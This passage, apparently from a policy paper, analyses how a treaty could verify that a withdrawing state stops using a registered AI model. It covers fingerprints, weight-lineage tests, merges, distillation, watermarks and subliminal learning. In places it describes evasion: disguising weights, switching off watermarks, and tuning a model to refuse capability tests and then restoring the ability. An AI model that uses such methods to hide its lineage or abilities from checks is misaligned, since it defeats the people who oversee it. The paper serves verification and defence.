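Other tests reword each question and measure how the answers change. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures each change against the model's average change, then compares the results for the two models. It did better than earlier methods of its type on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models built from seven base models. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a significant gap between tests that use only answers and tests that use weights, and says it is still difficult to establish a model's origin reliably from answers alone.

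Implanted fingerprints can give stronger evidence. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier schemes. One trains the model to answer 8 random-looking questions with a secret string, and counts a single correct reply as detection. The other uses 1,024 general questions with unusual answers, such as "Deutsch" for Germany's official language, and requires a set number of matches. If an unrelated model gave the expected answer 1% of the time, it would match on about 10 of the 1,024, so 500 matches would leave very little doubt that a model was a copy.

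However, an implanted fingerprint is much less useful if State A knows the questions that reveal it. So State A would have to let foreign inspectors train something secret into its best model, and its security services would reasonably suspect a back door. Natural fingerprints are weaker evidence but much easier to negotiate.

### False matches and missed matches

Many recent studies of these tests have a commercial purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), for instance, examines whether companies that resell access to well-known models really provide those models. *KBF* (2026) compares several tests for this problem, most of them on a pool of 16 models. One test uses 24 answers to measure how often it recognises the genuine model, and 60 more to check whether it recognises the suspect service less often. It allows a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest company.

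A reseller's customer checks whether a model differs from the one advertised, whereas investigators in a treaty case would check whether a model matches the registered one that State A denied using. The 1% setting would then be the chance of missing the registered model when it was there. It would not control the chance of a false accusation, which would depend on how often a different model passed the test. If 1% of unrelated models passed, investigators who checked 500 services running unrelated models would get about five false matches.

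*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) is closer to what a treaty needs, because it tests whether a suspect model still has the fingerprint of a known one. The two models count as a match if their agreement reaches μ + z × σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of agreement for unrelated models and z is a number the tester chooses. If unrelated models had a 50% chance of agreeing on each of 300 questions, like coin flips, μ would be 50% and σ about 2.9 percentage points, so a z of 4 would put the threshold at about 62%. Real models probably agree more often than that, since developers train them on much of the same text, so investigators would have to measure μ and σ on a wide range of unrelated models.

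State A's own new models would be the hardest to tell apart from the registered one, because the same engineers may train them on the same data. Before State A leaves the treaty, the treaty body should try its questions on State A's other models. It could also ask State A to train a small model twice from different random starting weights, to see how alike the two versions are.

Testing models through public services causes practical problems too. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can fail because settings and serving software affect the answers even when the provider is honest. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on the number of tokens a service reports, and lost half of its final test pairs to request limits, data policies and missing usage figures. The study counted these pairs as uninformative, not as evidence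 that the models differed. Treaty investigators should do the same if State A's service blocks their questions.

An operator who wants to hide a model can weaken many fingerprints, so a failed match is poor evidence that the registered model is absent. A successful match is more useful, but because the error rates are so uncertain, it should only create a presumption that the tested model comes from the registered one, which State A can rebut with its training records.

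## Covering fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions

State A is unlikely to keep using its registered model unchanged. Developers routinely adapt a model to a new task or shrink it to run on fewer chips, and most of these changes give the file a new hash. The fourth premise requires the restriction to cover these modified versions.

The illustrative clause does not yet cover all fine-tuned versions. Suppose State A fine-tunes its registered model on 1 billion tokens while it is still a member. This takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 13 minutes' work on its 1,000 chips. That is about 0.04% of the compute used in the original training and 3% of the reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. State A therefore never has to register the new version, and the clause covers only models that State A registered or should have registered. The ban on further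 training doesn't prevent this, because it begins on the day of exit. State A would leave the treaty with an unrestricted model nearly identical to its restricted one.

### What each change does to the file

Fine-tuning changes most or all of a model's weights, but usually by very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool for tracing open-weight models. One of the tool's measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that are the same apart from scale and close to 0 for unrelated lists. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against Llama 2.

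An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter for that matrix has 128,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many.

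The developer can merge the adapter permanently into the original weights or keep it in a separate file. If the adapter is kept separate, the original file still matches its registered hash, even though the model behaves differently when the adapter is used. The adapter cannot run without the original weights, but it is useful to anyone who already has a copy of those weights, so a ban on sharing should cover adapters too.

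Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by taking a weighted average of each number. It needs almost no computation. Hobbyists routinely merge open-weight models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same parent.

Pruning sets the less useful weights to zero, or removes whole rows and layers. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. If State A cut its weights from 8 bits each to 4, the file would shrink from 1,000 GB to 500 GB and fit on eight H100 chips instead of 16. The model would probably lose some quality, but it would be cheaper to run and easier to hide.

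A ban on further training could miss several of these changes. The draft's definition of training covers processes that optimise a model's parameters, and State A could argue that averaging or rounding the weights does not optimise anything. The clause should therefore cover versions made from the weights by any method.

### A rule based on descent

The simplest rule covers every version that inherits weights from a registered model, however much State A has changed those weights. Investigators would only have to prove that a version descends from the registered model, and State A could not escape the restrictions by training the model further.

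US regulators have used similarly broad wording. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Everalbum covered any model the company had developed wholly or partly with the wrongly obtained face data. The FTC's 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, took the same approach to children's data. Neither order set a minimum share of such data, so a company could not keep a model by showing that most of its training data was lawfully obtained.

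Licences for open-weight models can be even broader. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models defined derivatives to include modified versions, works based on Gemma, and other models trained to imitate it. Developers accept such terms in return for a free model, much as State A would accept the treaty's terms in return for permission to train. But a developer who dislikes the definition can choose another model, whereas a state that has left the treaty cannot renegotiate.

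The drawback is that descent doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is. A heavily pruned version that can only sort tax forms would face the same restriction as the full model. The rule also needs a cutoff for models that inherit only a trivial amount from the original.

### A cut-off based on computation

A European Union rule might supply the limit. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who has duties under the AI Act. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes them as non-binding. A company that significantly modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the Commission assumes a modification is significant when it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

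A treaty drafter might borrow that figure and exempt a version once its further training passed one third of the original training compute. For State A, the cut-off would be about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows what different amounts of further training would involve on State A's 1,000 chips.

| Further training, compared with the original | Tokens | Time | Original's share of the total computation |
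|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1 billion | 13 minutes | 99.96% |
| One third | 900 billion | 8 days | 75% |
| The same again | 2.7 trillion | 23 days | 50% |
| Nine times as much | 24 trillion | 7 months | 10% |

The cut-off would keep the lightly fine-tuned version under restriction and release the one State A had spent eight days improving. Training the released version would have taken about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP in total, more than the draft would have let State A use in a single run. It would probably be State A's best model, and three-quarters of its training computation would come from training the restricted original.

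The EU rule works in the opposite direction, because heavier retraining brings more regulation. The new provider's duties are generally limited to its own modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, but anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties for such models. The one-third figure is used to determine who has to do the paperwork and was never meant to measure when a model stops being the old one.

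Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that, under the guidelines, a model that its original provider trains further always counts as the same model, regardless of the computation used. This rule is a better one for a treaty to copy than the rule for other developers. The treaty would have to count everyone under State A's jurisdiction as the original provider, or the developer could hand the weights to another company for retraining.

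A much higher cut-off would be easier to defend. After seven months of further training, the original would account for only a tenth of the total computation, and it would seem odd to call the result the old model. But State A could have started that run from random weights and finished only 23 days later. A state that wants a model not derived from the old one can accept that delay, so the treaty does not really need a computation cut-off.

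A US export rule of January 2025 directly controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. State A's model was trained with less than a hundredth of that computation, so a treaty with the same threshold would not cover the model or nearly anything made from it.

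### A test of what the version can do

Under a capability rule, the treaty would name the abilities that justify the restriction, such as finding software vulnerabilities at an expert level. A version would stay restricted only if it had one of these abilities. State A could then use its pruned tax-form model freely.

A capability rule follows the danger more closely, but it works badly as the only rule. Investigators who find a modified version would have to run it through a full set of tests. State A could fine-tune the model to refuse certain tasks, pass the tests, and then restore the ability with another short run. Without any link to descent, the rule would also cover new models that State A trains after exit, which the restriction is not meant to cover.

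It works better to restrict versions based on descent, with an exception based on capability. A version made from the registered weights would stay restricted unless State A asked the treaty body to test it and the body found that it lacked the named abilities. State A would have to provide the weights for testing, and if it changed the version further, the new version would be restricted again. This burden is fair because State A knows how it made the version and investigators do not.

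### How a lineage test works

Applying a rule based on descent requires evidence that one model descends from another. If investigators have both models' files, they can run a lineage test, which gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the models were independent (the null hypothesis). A p-value of 0.01 means that about one in 100 unrelated pairs would look at least this similar. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that the models are related, because that probability also depends on the other evidence.

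*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if their training began from separate random weights, even if the developers used the same data. The test relies on the fact that each layer of a neural network contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. If two developers start from different random weights, there is no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning normally leaves each unit where it was in the parent model.

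The simplest version of the test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with the suspect. If the unshuffled model resembles the suspect more closely than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1 in 100. A smaller p-value needs more shuffles, which soon becomes slow.

The faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once. It then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions:

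r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If there are five units and only the fourth and fifth have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. Unrelated models give an r near zero. Llama 2's smallest version has about 11,000 units per layer, so even an r of 0.1 would be more than ten standard deviations from zero. The researchers turn each layer's r into a p-value and combine the p-values across layers.

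Researchers tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The faster tests found every related pair, with p-values too small for the computer to store as ordinary numbers. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Llemma was still easy to recognise as a version of Llama 2, even though this extra training was 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget and so exceeded a one-third cut-off.

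The hardest case for tests based on answers is two models trained by the same engineers on the same data. In an experiment that bears on this case, Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models from different random weights and compared them at four points during training. The lowest of the 16 p-values from their four tests was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many results. A weight comparison should therefore clear State A if it really trained a new model from scratch after leaving.

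### Pruned, quantised and merged models

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested a wider range of changes. In most language models, each layer adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Thakur and Khoury multiply together the matrices that produce this correction and remove a pattern that all trained models tend to share:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

M is the product of the matrices, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries, and d is its width. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the remainders R of matching layers.

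On small language models with about 30 million parameters, lineage scores averaged 0.999 for quantised versions, 0.998 for models with a merged adapter, 0.980 for fine-tuned models and 0.937 for pruned ones. No pruned version scored below 0.855, even with 70% of its weights removed. Distilled models, which imitate the original, averaged 0.002, about the same as independently trained models at 0.003, so a lineage test cannot identify them.

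The scores also distinguished public models derived from Llama 2 from independent ones. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336, but this was still far above the seven independent models with the same layout, which all scored below 0.001. *SELF* (2025), which uses a different weight fingerprint, recognised all the pruned relatives of Llama 2 that it tested.

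These results are less conclusive for a tribunal than they look. Thakur and Khoury declare two models related if their score is higher than that of every independent model in a comparison group. With seven independent models, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 8. To reach 1 in 100, investigators would need 99 independent models with the same layout as State A's, and there may be none. The shuffling test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by making the comparison group from the registered model.

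Investigators may not need the whole registered model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, roughly 1% to 2%, and always samples the same positions. It made no errors on 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairings. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The suggested deposit of 1% of State A's weights could therefore be enough to recognise many modified versions, as long as the treaty body chose which parts to keep.

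A determined owner can disguise weights well enough to defeat some lineage tests, and none of these studies reports a test that works against every disguise.

### Parents and siblings

Even a very small p-value from Zhu and colleagues' test doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether one was fine-tuned from the other or both came from a common ancestor. If State A built its registered model from an open-weight one, thousands of other models might share that ancestor, and all of them could test as related to State A's.

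For each registered model, the register should therefore name any earlier model whose weights the developer started from, and the treaty body should keep a copy of that earlier model if it is public. Investigators could then check whether a suspect file is closer to the registered model or to the earlier one. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) studies a similar problem, separating models with independent origins from those that belong to the same series or share a base. Training records would still be the best evidence of which version came first.

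### When the weights are out of reach

If State A offers a modified version only as an online service, investigators have to work from its answers. Fine-tuning changes those answers, so investigators can't rely on a close match with the registered model's. They can instead test whether the service resembles that model more than it resembles others.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another. They give the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models the same random prompts, and count how often the suspect's next token matches that of each other model. The test finds descent only if the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

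Suppose a service agrees with State A's registered model on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 500. The difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly 3 in a million. The test then corrects for the number of controls, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result.

On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The share of correct positives would probably be lower in treaty work, because most models in the collections were derived from others, whereas hardly any of the services that investigators check would be running State A's model. The p-value also shows only that the two models are unusually similar. Two medical models trained on the same textbooks might agree more often than the controls do, even if neither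 was derived from the other.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses stronger evidence, the order of the original developer's training data. Models tend to memorise later examples slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of the order survive fine-tuning. The researchers measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and correlate it with the example's place in the order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance.

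The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the test gave a p-value of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. It also suggested that the public documentation for one widely used research model lists the wrong training data. Inspectors could use the test in the same way to check a register entry before State A leaves.

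State A would not have to reveal all its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order of the training data, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. This would be easy to add to the register, and State A would accept it much more readily than depositing its weights. The test works best when the service reports the probability of each token, but the researchers also got low p-values by estimating the probabilities from ordinary text answers.

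*Stemma* (2026) proposes another test for services that return only text. Constructing the test's questions requires the original model's token probabilities, so the treaty body would have to prepare the questions before the state leaves or keep a full copy of the model. The test also assumes that nobody has adapted the service to evade it, but a state hiding a breach would have reason to do so.

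### A merge that is 1% restricted model

Suppose State A leaves the treaty, trains a new model from scratch with the same layout as the restricted one, and merges in 1% of the restricted model. Each weight in the merged model is 0.99 times the new model's value plus 0.01 times the restricted model's. A strict descent rule would bar State A from running the merged model.

Merging 1% of a restricted model into a model trained from separate random weights would contribute almost nothing. The two models do not store the same skill in the same place, so the merge mostly adds noise. Merging is more useful when both models have a recent common ancestor. If that ancestor is the registered model, both parents are already under restriction and the percentage doesn't matter. If it is an open-weight model, the merge passes on about 1% of whatever further training changed in the restricted model.

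Investigators would also struggle to prove such a small share. Because most merging methods are close to a weighted sum, Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the recipe by finding the shares that best reproduce the merged weights:

merged weights ≈ α₁ × parent 1 + α₂ × parent 2 + …, where the shares α add up to 1

Monarch-7B's developer had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the method estimated them at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The largest error was 1.1 percentage points, more than the whole restricted share in State A's merge. The method also needs a list of possible parents. When the list for another model omitted its true parent, the method assigned 44% to a grandparent.

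A fixed minimum share, such as 5%, would spare investigators these disputes, but it would be easy to abuse if it applied to each merge separately. After 14 merges of 5% each, the restricted model would make up about 51% of the result. The treaty would therefore have to count the share across the whole chain of merges. It also couldn't restrict a model in proportion to that share, as nuclear safeguards can with plutonium from mixed fuel, because State A either runs the file or doesn't.

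A better test would be whether the restricted weights make any difference. State A could give the treaty body the other parent models and the merging recipe. The body could then repeat the merge without the restricted model, which takes very little compute, and test both results. If they performed equally well, the restriction on the original merge would end. State A could also avoid the procedure by using the version without the restricted model, which it claims is just as good.

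The illustrative clause could then include a sixth paragraph:

> 6. This Article also covers any adapter for a covered model and any version made from its weights, by any method, before or after exit. It no longer covers a version if the withdrawing State submits that version for testing and the treaty body finds that it lacks the listed capabilities or that the covered weights do not improve it.

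The version that State A fine-tuned for 13 minutes before leaving would now fall under the restriction, although it never had a register entry of its own. State A could still run the 1% merge, but only after giving the treaty body enough to repeat the merge.

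## Covering models trained on a restricted model's outputs

The sixth paragraph of the illustrative clause covers versions made from a registered model's weights. Distillation trains a new model using the registered model's outputs rather than its weights, so it falls outside that paragraph. The fifth paragraph would even protect the new model, because it exempts any model that State A trains from scratch after exit.

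### How a student learns from its teacher

Distillation starts with a set of prompts. The teacher answers them, and the developer usually throws out wrong or badly formed answers. The student then goes through each remaining answer, predicting one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, measures the gap between the two models:

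loss on answers = −(1/N) × Σ log q(teacher's token)

N is the number of tokens, and q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "blue" and the student gave "blue" a 50% chance, that token adds 0.69 to the sum.

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also use the teacher's probability for every possible next token:

loss on probabilities = (1/N) × Σ p × log(p / q)

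Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token at every position. If the teacher gives "blue" 70% and "red" 30%, and the student gives each 50%, the loss at that position is 0.08. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. The student learns more from each position this way than from the written answer alone, since "blue" doesn't show that the teacher gave "red" 30%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities.

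Neither loss compares the two models' weights. Very different sets of weights can produce similar answers, so a lineage test cannot link a student that starts from its own random weights to its teacher. If the student is much smaller than the teacher, investigators also can't compare the two sets of weights number by number.

### State A's student

State A could distil its registered model into a student with 10 billion parameters, using 20 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. The training would use 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 12% of the reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would take about 50 minutes on State A's 1,000 chips.

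Writing the answers takes more computation than training on them. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, the teacher needs 2 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^10), or 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if the treaty counted both steps, the total would be under a third of the threshold. The student would take up about 10 GB, compared with 1,000 GB for the teacher, and would run on a single H100.

Twenty billion tokens is very little text for training a 10-billion-parameter model from random weights. The student would have two tokens per parameter, compared with 54 per active parameter for the registered model. State A would more likely start with an open-weight model that is already good at language and use the teacher's answers to improve it. A lineage test would then correctly identify the open-weight model as the student's ancestor, but would show nothing about State A's own model.

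State A would break the ban on deployment if it ran the registered model after exit to produce any training text. But it can lawfully produce the text while it is still a member. At about four bytes per token, 20 billion tokens fill 80 GB, and State A could keep that file and train student models on it for years after leaving.

### What a student keeps and loses

A student model can gain a lot from a small set of good answers. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter teacher model solve 5,000 mathematics problems. They kept about 2,000 to 2,400 of its worked solutions, depending on the version of the experiment, and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on them. The student's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%.

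The student's starting ability also matters. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) distilled one teacher into 24 kinds of student. Afterwards, scores on the same mathematics test ranged from about 1% for models with 135 million parameters to over 90% for some with 4 billion.

These experiments tested a narrow skill and do not show that a 10-billion-parameter student would match a trillion-parameter teacher in general. The student would probably know fewer facts and do worse on tasks that the training answers did not cover. But it could be trained further after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than either method alone.

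According to *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), student models often lose their teacher's safe behaviour, such as resistance to attempts to make it produce harmful material. The other members might therefore have reason to worry about a student even if it is less capable than the registered model. If a restriction covered only the teacher, State A could still use a smaller, cheaper model with fewer safeguards.

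### The 2026 disputes over distillation

Distillation became a dispute between the United States and China in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic could not measure exactly how much the companies had gained, but its head of threat intelligence called the improvement "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The companies had not replied to Fox's request for comment.

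The same month, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that many people have accused the American companies themselves of training on others' data without permission.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took up the complaint in a joint warning to American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that distillation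 is the core of the companies' development strategy and has shortened development times and cut training costs.

The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious use, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but this advice is not binding. Anthropic has since reported further distillation campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

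China rejected the claims the next day, calling them "unfounded accusations" and saying that distillation is a common technique, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China later threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. The same article cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data.

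State A's 20 billion tokens are on a similar scale, since they would come to 1,250 tokens for each of 16 million exchanges. Anthropic found the campaigns in its own records because the companies had to send their questions to its servers. But State A's developers already hold the teacher model and can run it on their own computers. Query limits and customer checks therefore do nothing to stop State A from distilling its own model after exit. They would help only if State A had given up its copy and used the model through a data centre in a remaining member state.

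### Watermarks that carry over into students

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words determine choices that would otherwise be random, such as whether to write "grey" or "overcast". Anyone with the key can check a text for the pattern. Such watermarks are becoming common because the EU has required providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026.

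In one widely used scheme, which *TextSeal* builds on, the key gives every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random. The model picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's ordinary probability. To check a text, the detector adds up:

score = −Σ ln(1 − R)

Text without a watermark scores about 1 per token. Watermarked text scores about 1.5 if the model chooses between two equally likely tokens each time. Over 1,000 such choices, the difference would be nearly 16 standard deviations. The score rises much less where only one word fits, which is why watermarks are sparser in factual passages and computer code.

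Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. With access to the second model's weights, they could detect the watermark with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

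Investigators who can only query a service have a harder task. Chang and colleagues take about a million tokens of a suspect model's answers and calculate how training on them would change the weights of a small reference model. They do the same for text marked with the teacher's real key and for text marked with each of 999 decoy keys. If the effect of the real key's text is closer to that of the suspect's answers than any decoy's is, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

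They tried this on 1,200 students per setting. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the test found 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method found 29% and 1.3%. These are good results for a test that sees only text, but a treaty investigation would meet several of its weak points:

- The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training answers carried the watermark.
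- It worked poorly outside the subject of the distillation. A three-token watermark in students trained on mathematics was detectable in 83% of them from their mathematics answers, but in only 4% from their code, at a 1% false-alarm rate.
- Further fine-tuning on general reasoning text reduced detection to the level of chance. A test with access to the weights still found most of these students, but it used the original distillation answers, which State A would not hand over.

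The larger difficulty is that State A can turn the watermark off, because it controls the software that picks each token and adds the mark. In principle, developers could build the mark into the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained models to produce watermarked text without special software, but the models lost this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. The paper also warns that someone could forge a model's watermark, so a rival could plant marked text where State A's developers were likely to collect it.

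Watermarks are more useful for answers that State A's public service gives while the state is still a member, because the treaty can require them then. The treaty body would need access to the detector before State A leaves. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a similar arrangement, in which regulators and some other organisations can use the company's detector in a private preview.

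### Answers altered to spoil distillation

Savani and colleagues tried to make a teacher's answers useless for training while keeping them useful to readers. Their method changes the score that decides which token comes next:

new score = (log p) / τ + λ × Δ

The first term reflects how likely the teacher normally is to choose a token, with τ controlling how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a stand-in student, and λ sets how much that harm counts. In one test, the teacher still got 70% of problems right, but a student trained on its altered answers did worse than before training. Using randomness alone to make the answers equally useless for training cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The stand-in and the real student had different designs, so the developer didn't need to know exactly which model a distiller would train.

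The protection may not last. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of alteration, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the students were trained further with reinforcement learning, the two milder settings made almost no difference. The strongest still made a difference, but few people would want to use a teacher that had lost 86% of its performance.

Altered answers can also look odd. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found a model switching languages partway through its reasoning about an English question. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that such answers are statistically distinguishable from normal ones, and propose a less visible method that hindered four student models. All these methods need a provider that wants to stop the distillation. State A would leave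 them off, so they too are useful only when another state hosts the model.

### Hidden traits

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers, train a student model on what remains, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers "cats" much more often than it did before training.

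The trait could serve as a fingerprint that State A could not remove by checking the training data for suspicious content, but Cloud and colleagues found that it passed reliably only if teacher and student shared a base model. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

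Tang and colleagues found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and designs, but it was far weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. Among the runs that beat every control, the median increase in the preference was 35 percentage points with the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the data differed.

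Abilities can pass from one model to another in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of a small adapter, whereas Tang and colleagues still saw it. Small changes in the test can also alter the result. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named the wolf in 50% of answers when the test included the background instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

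Hidden traits are strongest as evidence when State A starts the student from the registered model or its ancestor, but a comparison of weights will usually show that connection anyway. The trait could still be a useful clue if State A offered the student only as an online service, where investigators could not inspect the weights, but they could not safely treat its absence as proof of innocence.

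### A ban on training with the model's outputs

The simplest legal remedy is to forbid State A from training other models on a covered model's outputs. The clause already stops State A from running the covered model after exit, so this ban would mainly apply to outputs saved beforehand. It should also cover models trained on those outputs before exit. Otherwise, State A could finish training one in its last week as a member and keep it after leaving.

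The ban has to define outputs broadly, because a developer can train a student model on a teacher's probabilities without using any of its text, or have the teacher grade the student's own answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a student trained only on another model's scores picked up a traceable mark. Subliminal learning is a reason to include outputs that look harmless, such as lists of numbers, because filtering them for content doesn't necessarily remove the teacher's influence.

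The main objection to covering these models is that developers may train on a restricted model's outputs by accident. If State A's model has answered the public's questions for two years, some of its answers will be on the web, and any developer that collects web text will collect them too. Even people hired to write training examples may use a chatbot to write them, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues noted. A ban that covered every such case would make nearly all new training in State A unlawful.

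A percentage limit would not solve this. If State A trained a new model on 2.7 trillion tokens and the treaty allowed 1% to come from the old model, State A could use 27 billion tokens of its answers. The whole distillation set in the example was only 20 billion. It is better to ask whether the developer chose the outputs knowingly. A general collection of web pages would be lawful, but a file of answers taken from the model's own servers would not:

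> 7. The withdrawing State shall not knowingly select a covered model's outputs to train another model, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Outputs include text, probabilities and scores produced before or after exit. Despite paragraph 5, a model trained on outputs selected in this way, before or after exit, is a covered model.

Because the student becomes a covered model, the ban also applies to a second student trained on the first one's answers. It does not stop a company in a country outside the treaty from collecting State A's public answers, training a student on them and publishing it. State A could then download that student like anyone else, unless investigators showed that State A had arranged its training and release.

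It is hard to prove what developers knew once inspectors have left. A whistleblower or an internal message might reveal that they had used the saved file, but examining the finished student model usually wouldn't.

### A presumption that a similar model is derived

The treaty could instead put the burden of proof on State A. Nuclear exporters did this by presuming that any plant of the same type built within 20 years used their technology. A similar rule would presume that a model was trained on the registered model's outputs if it resembled that model and was deployed soon after exit.

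An independently trained model would often look as if it had been trained on the restricted model's outputs, especially if State A's engineers trained it on the same data as the restricted model. A lineage test can show that the engineers did not copy the old weights, but it cannot rule out distillation, because a distilled model would also pass. Fast development is weak evidence of distillation too, since State A can train a comparable model in 23 days without using the restricted model's outputs.

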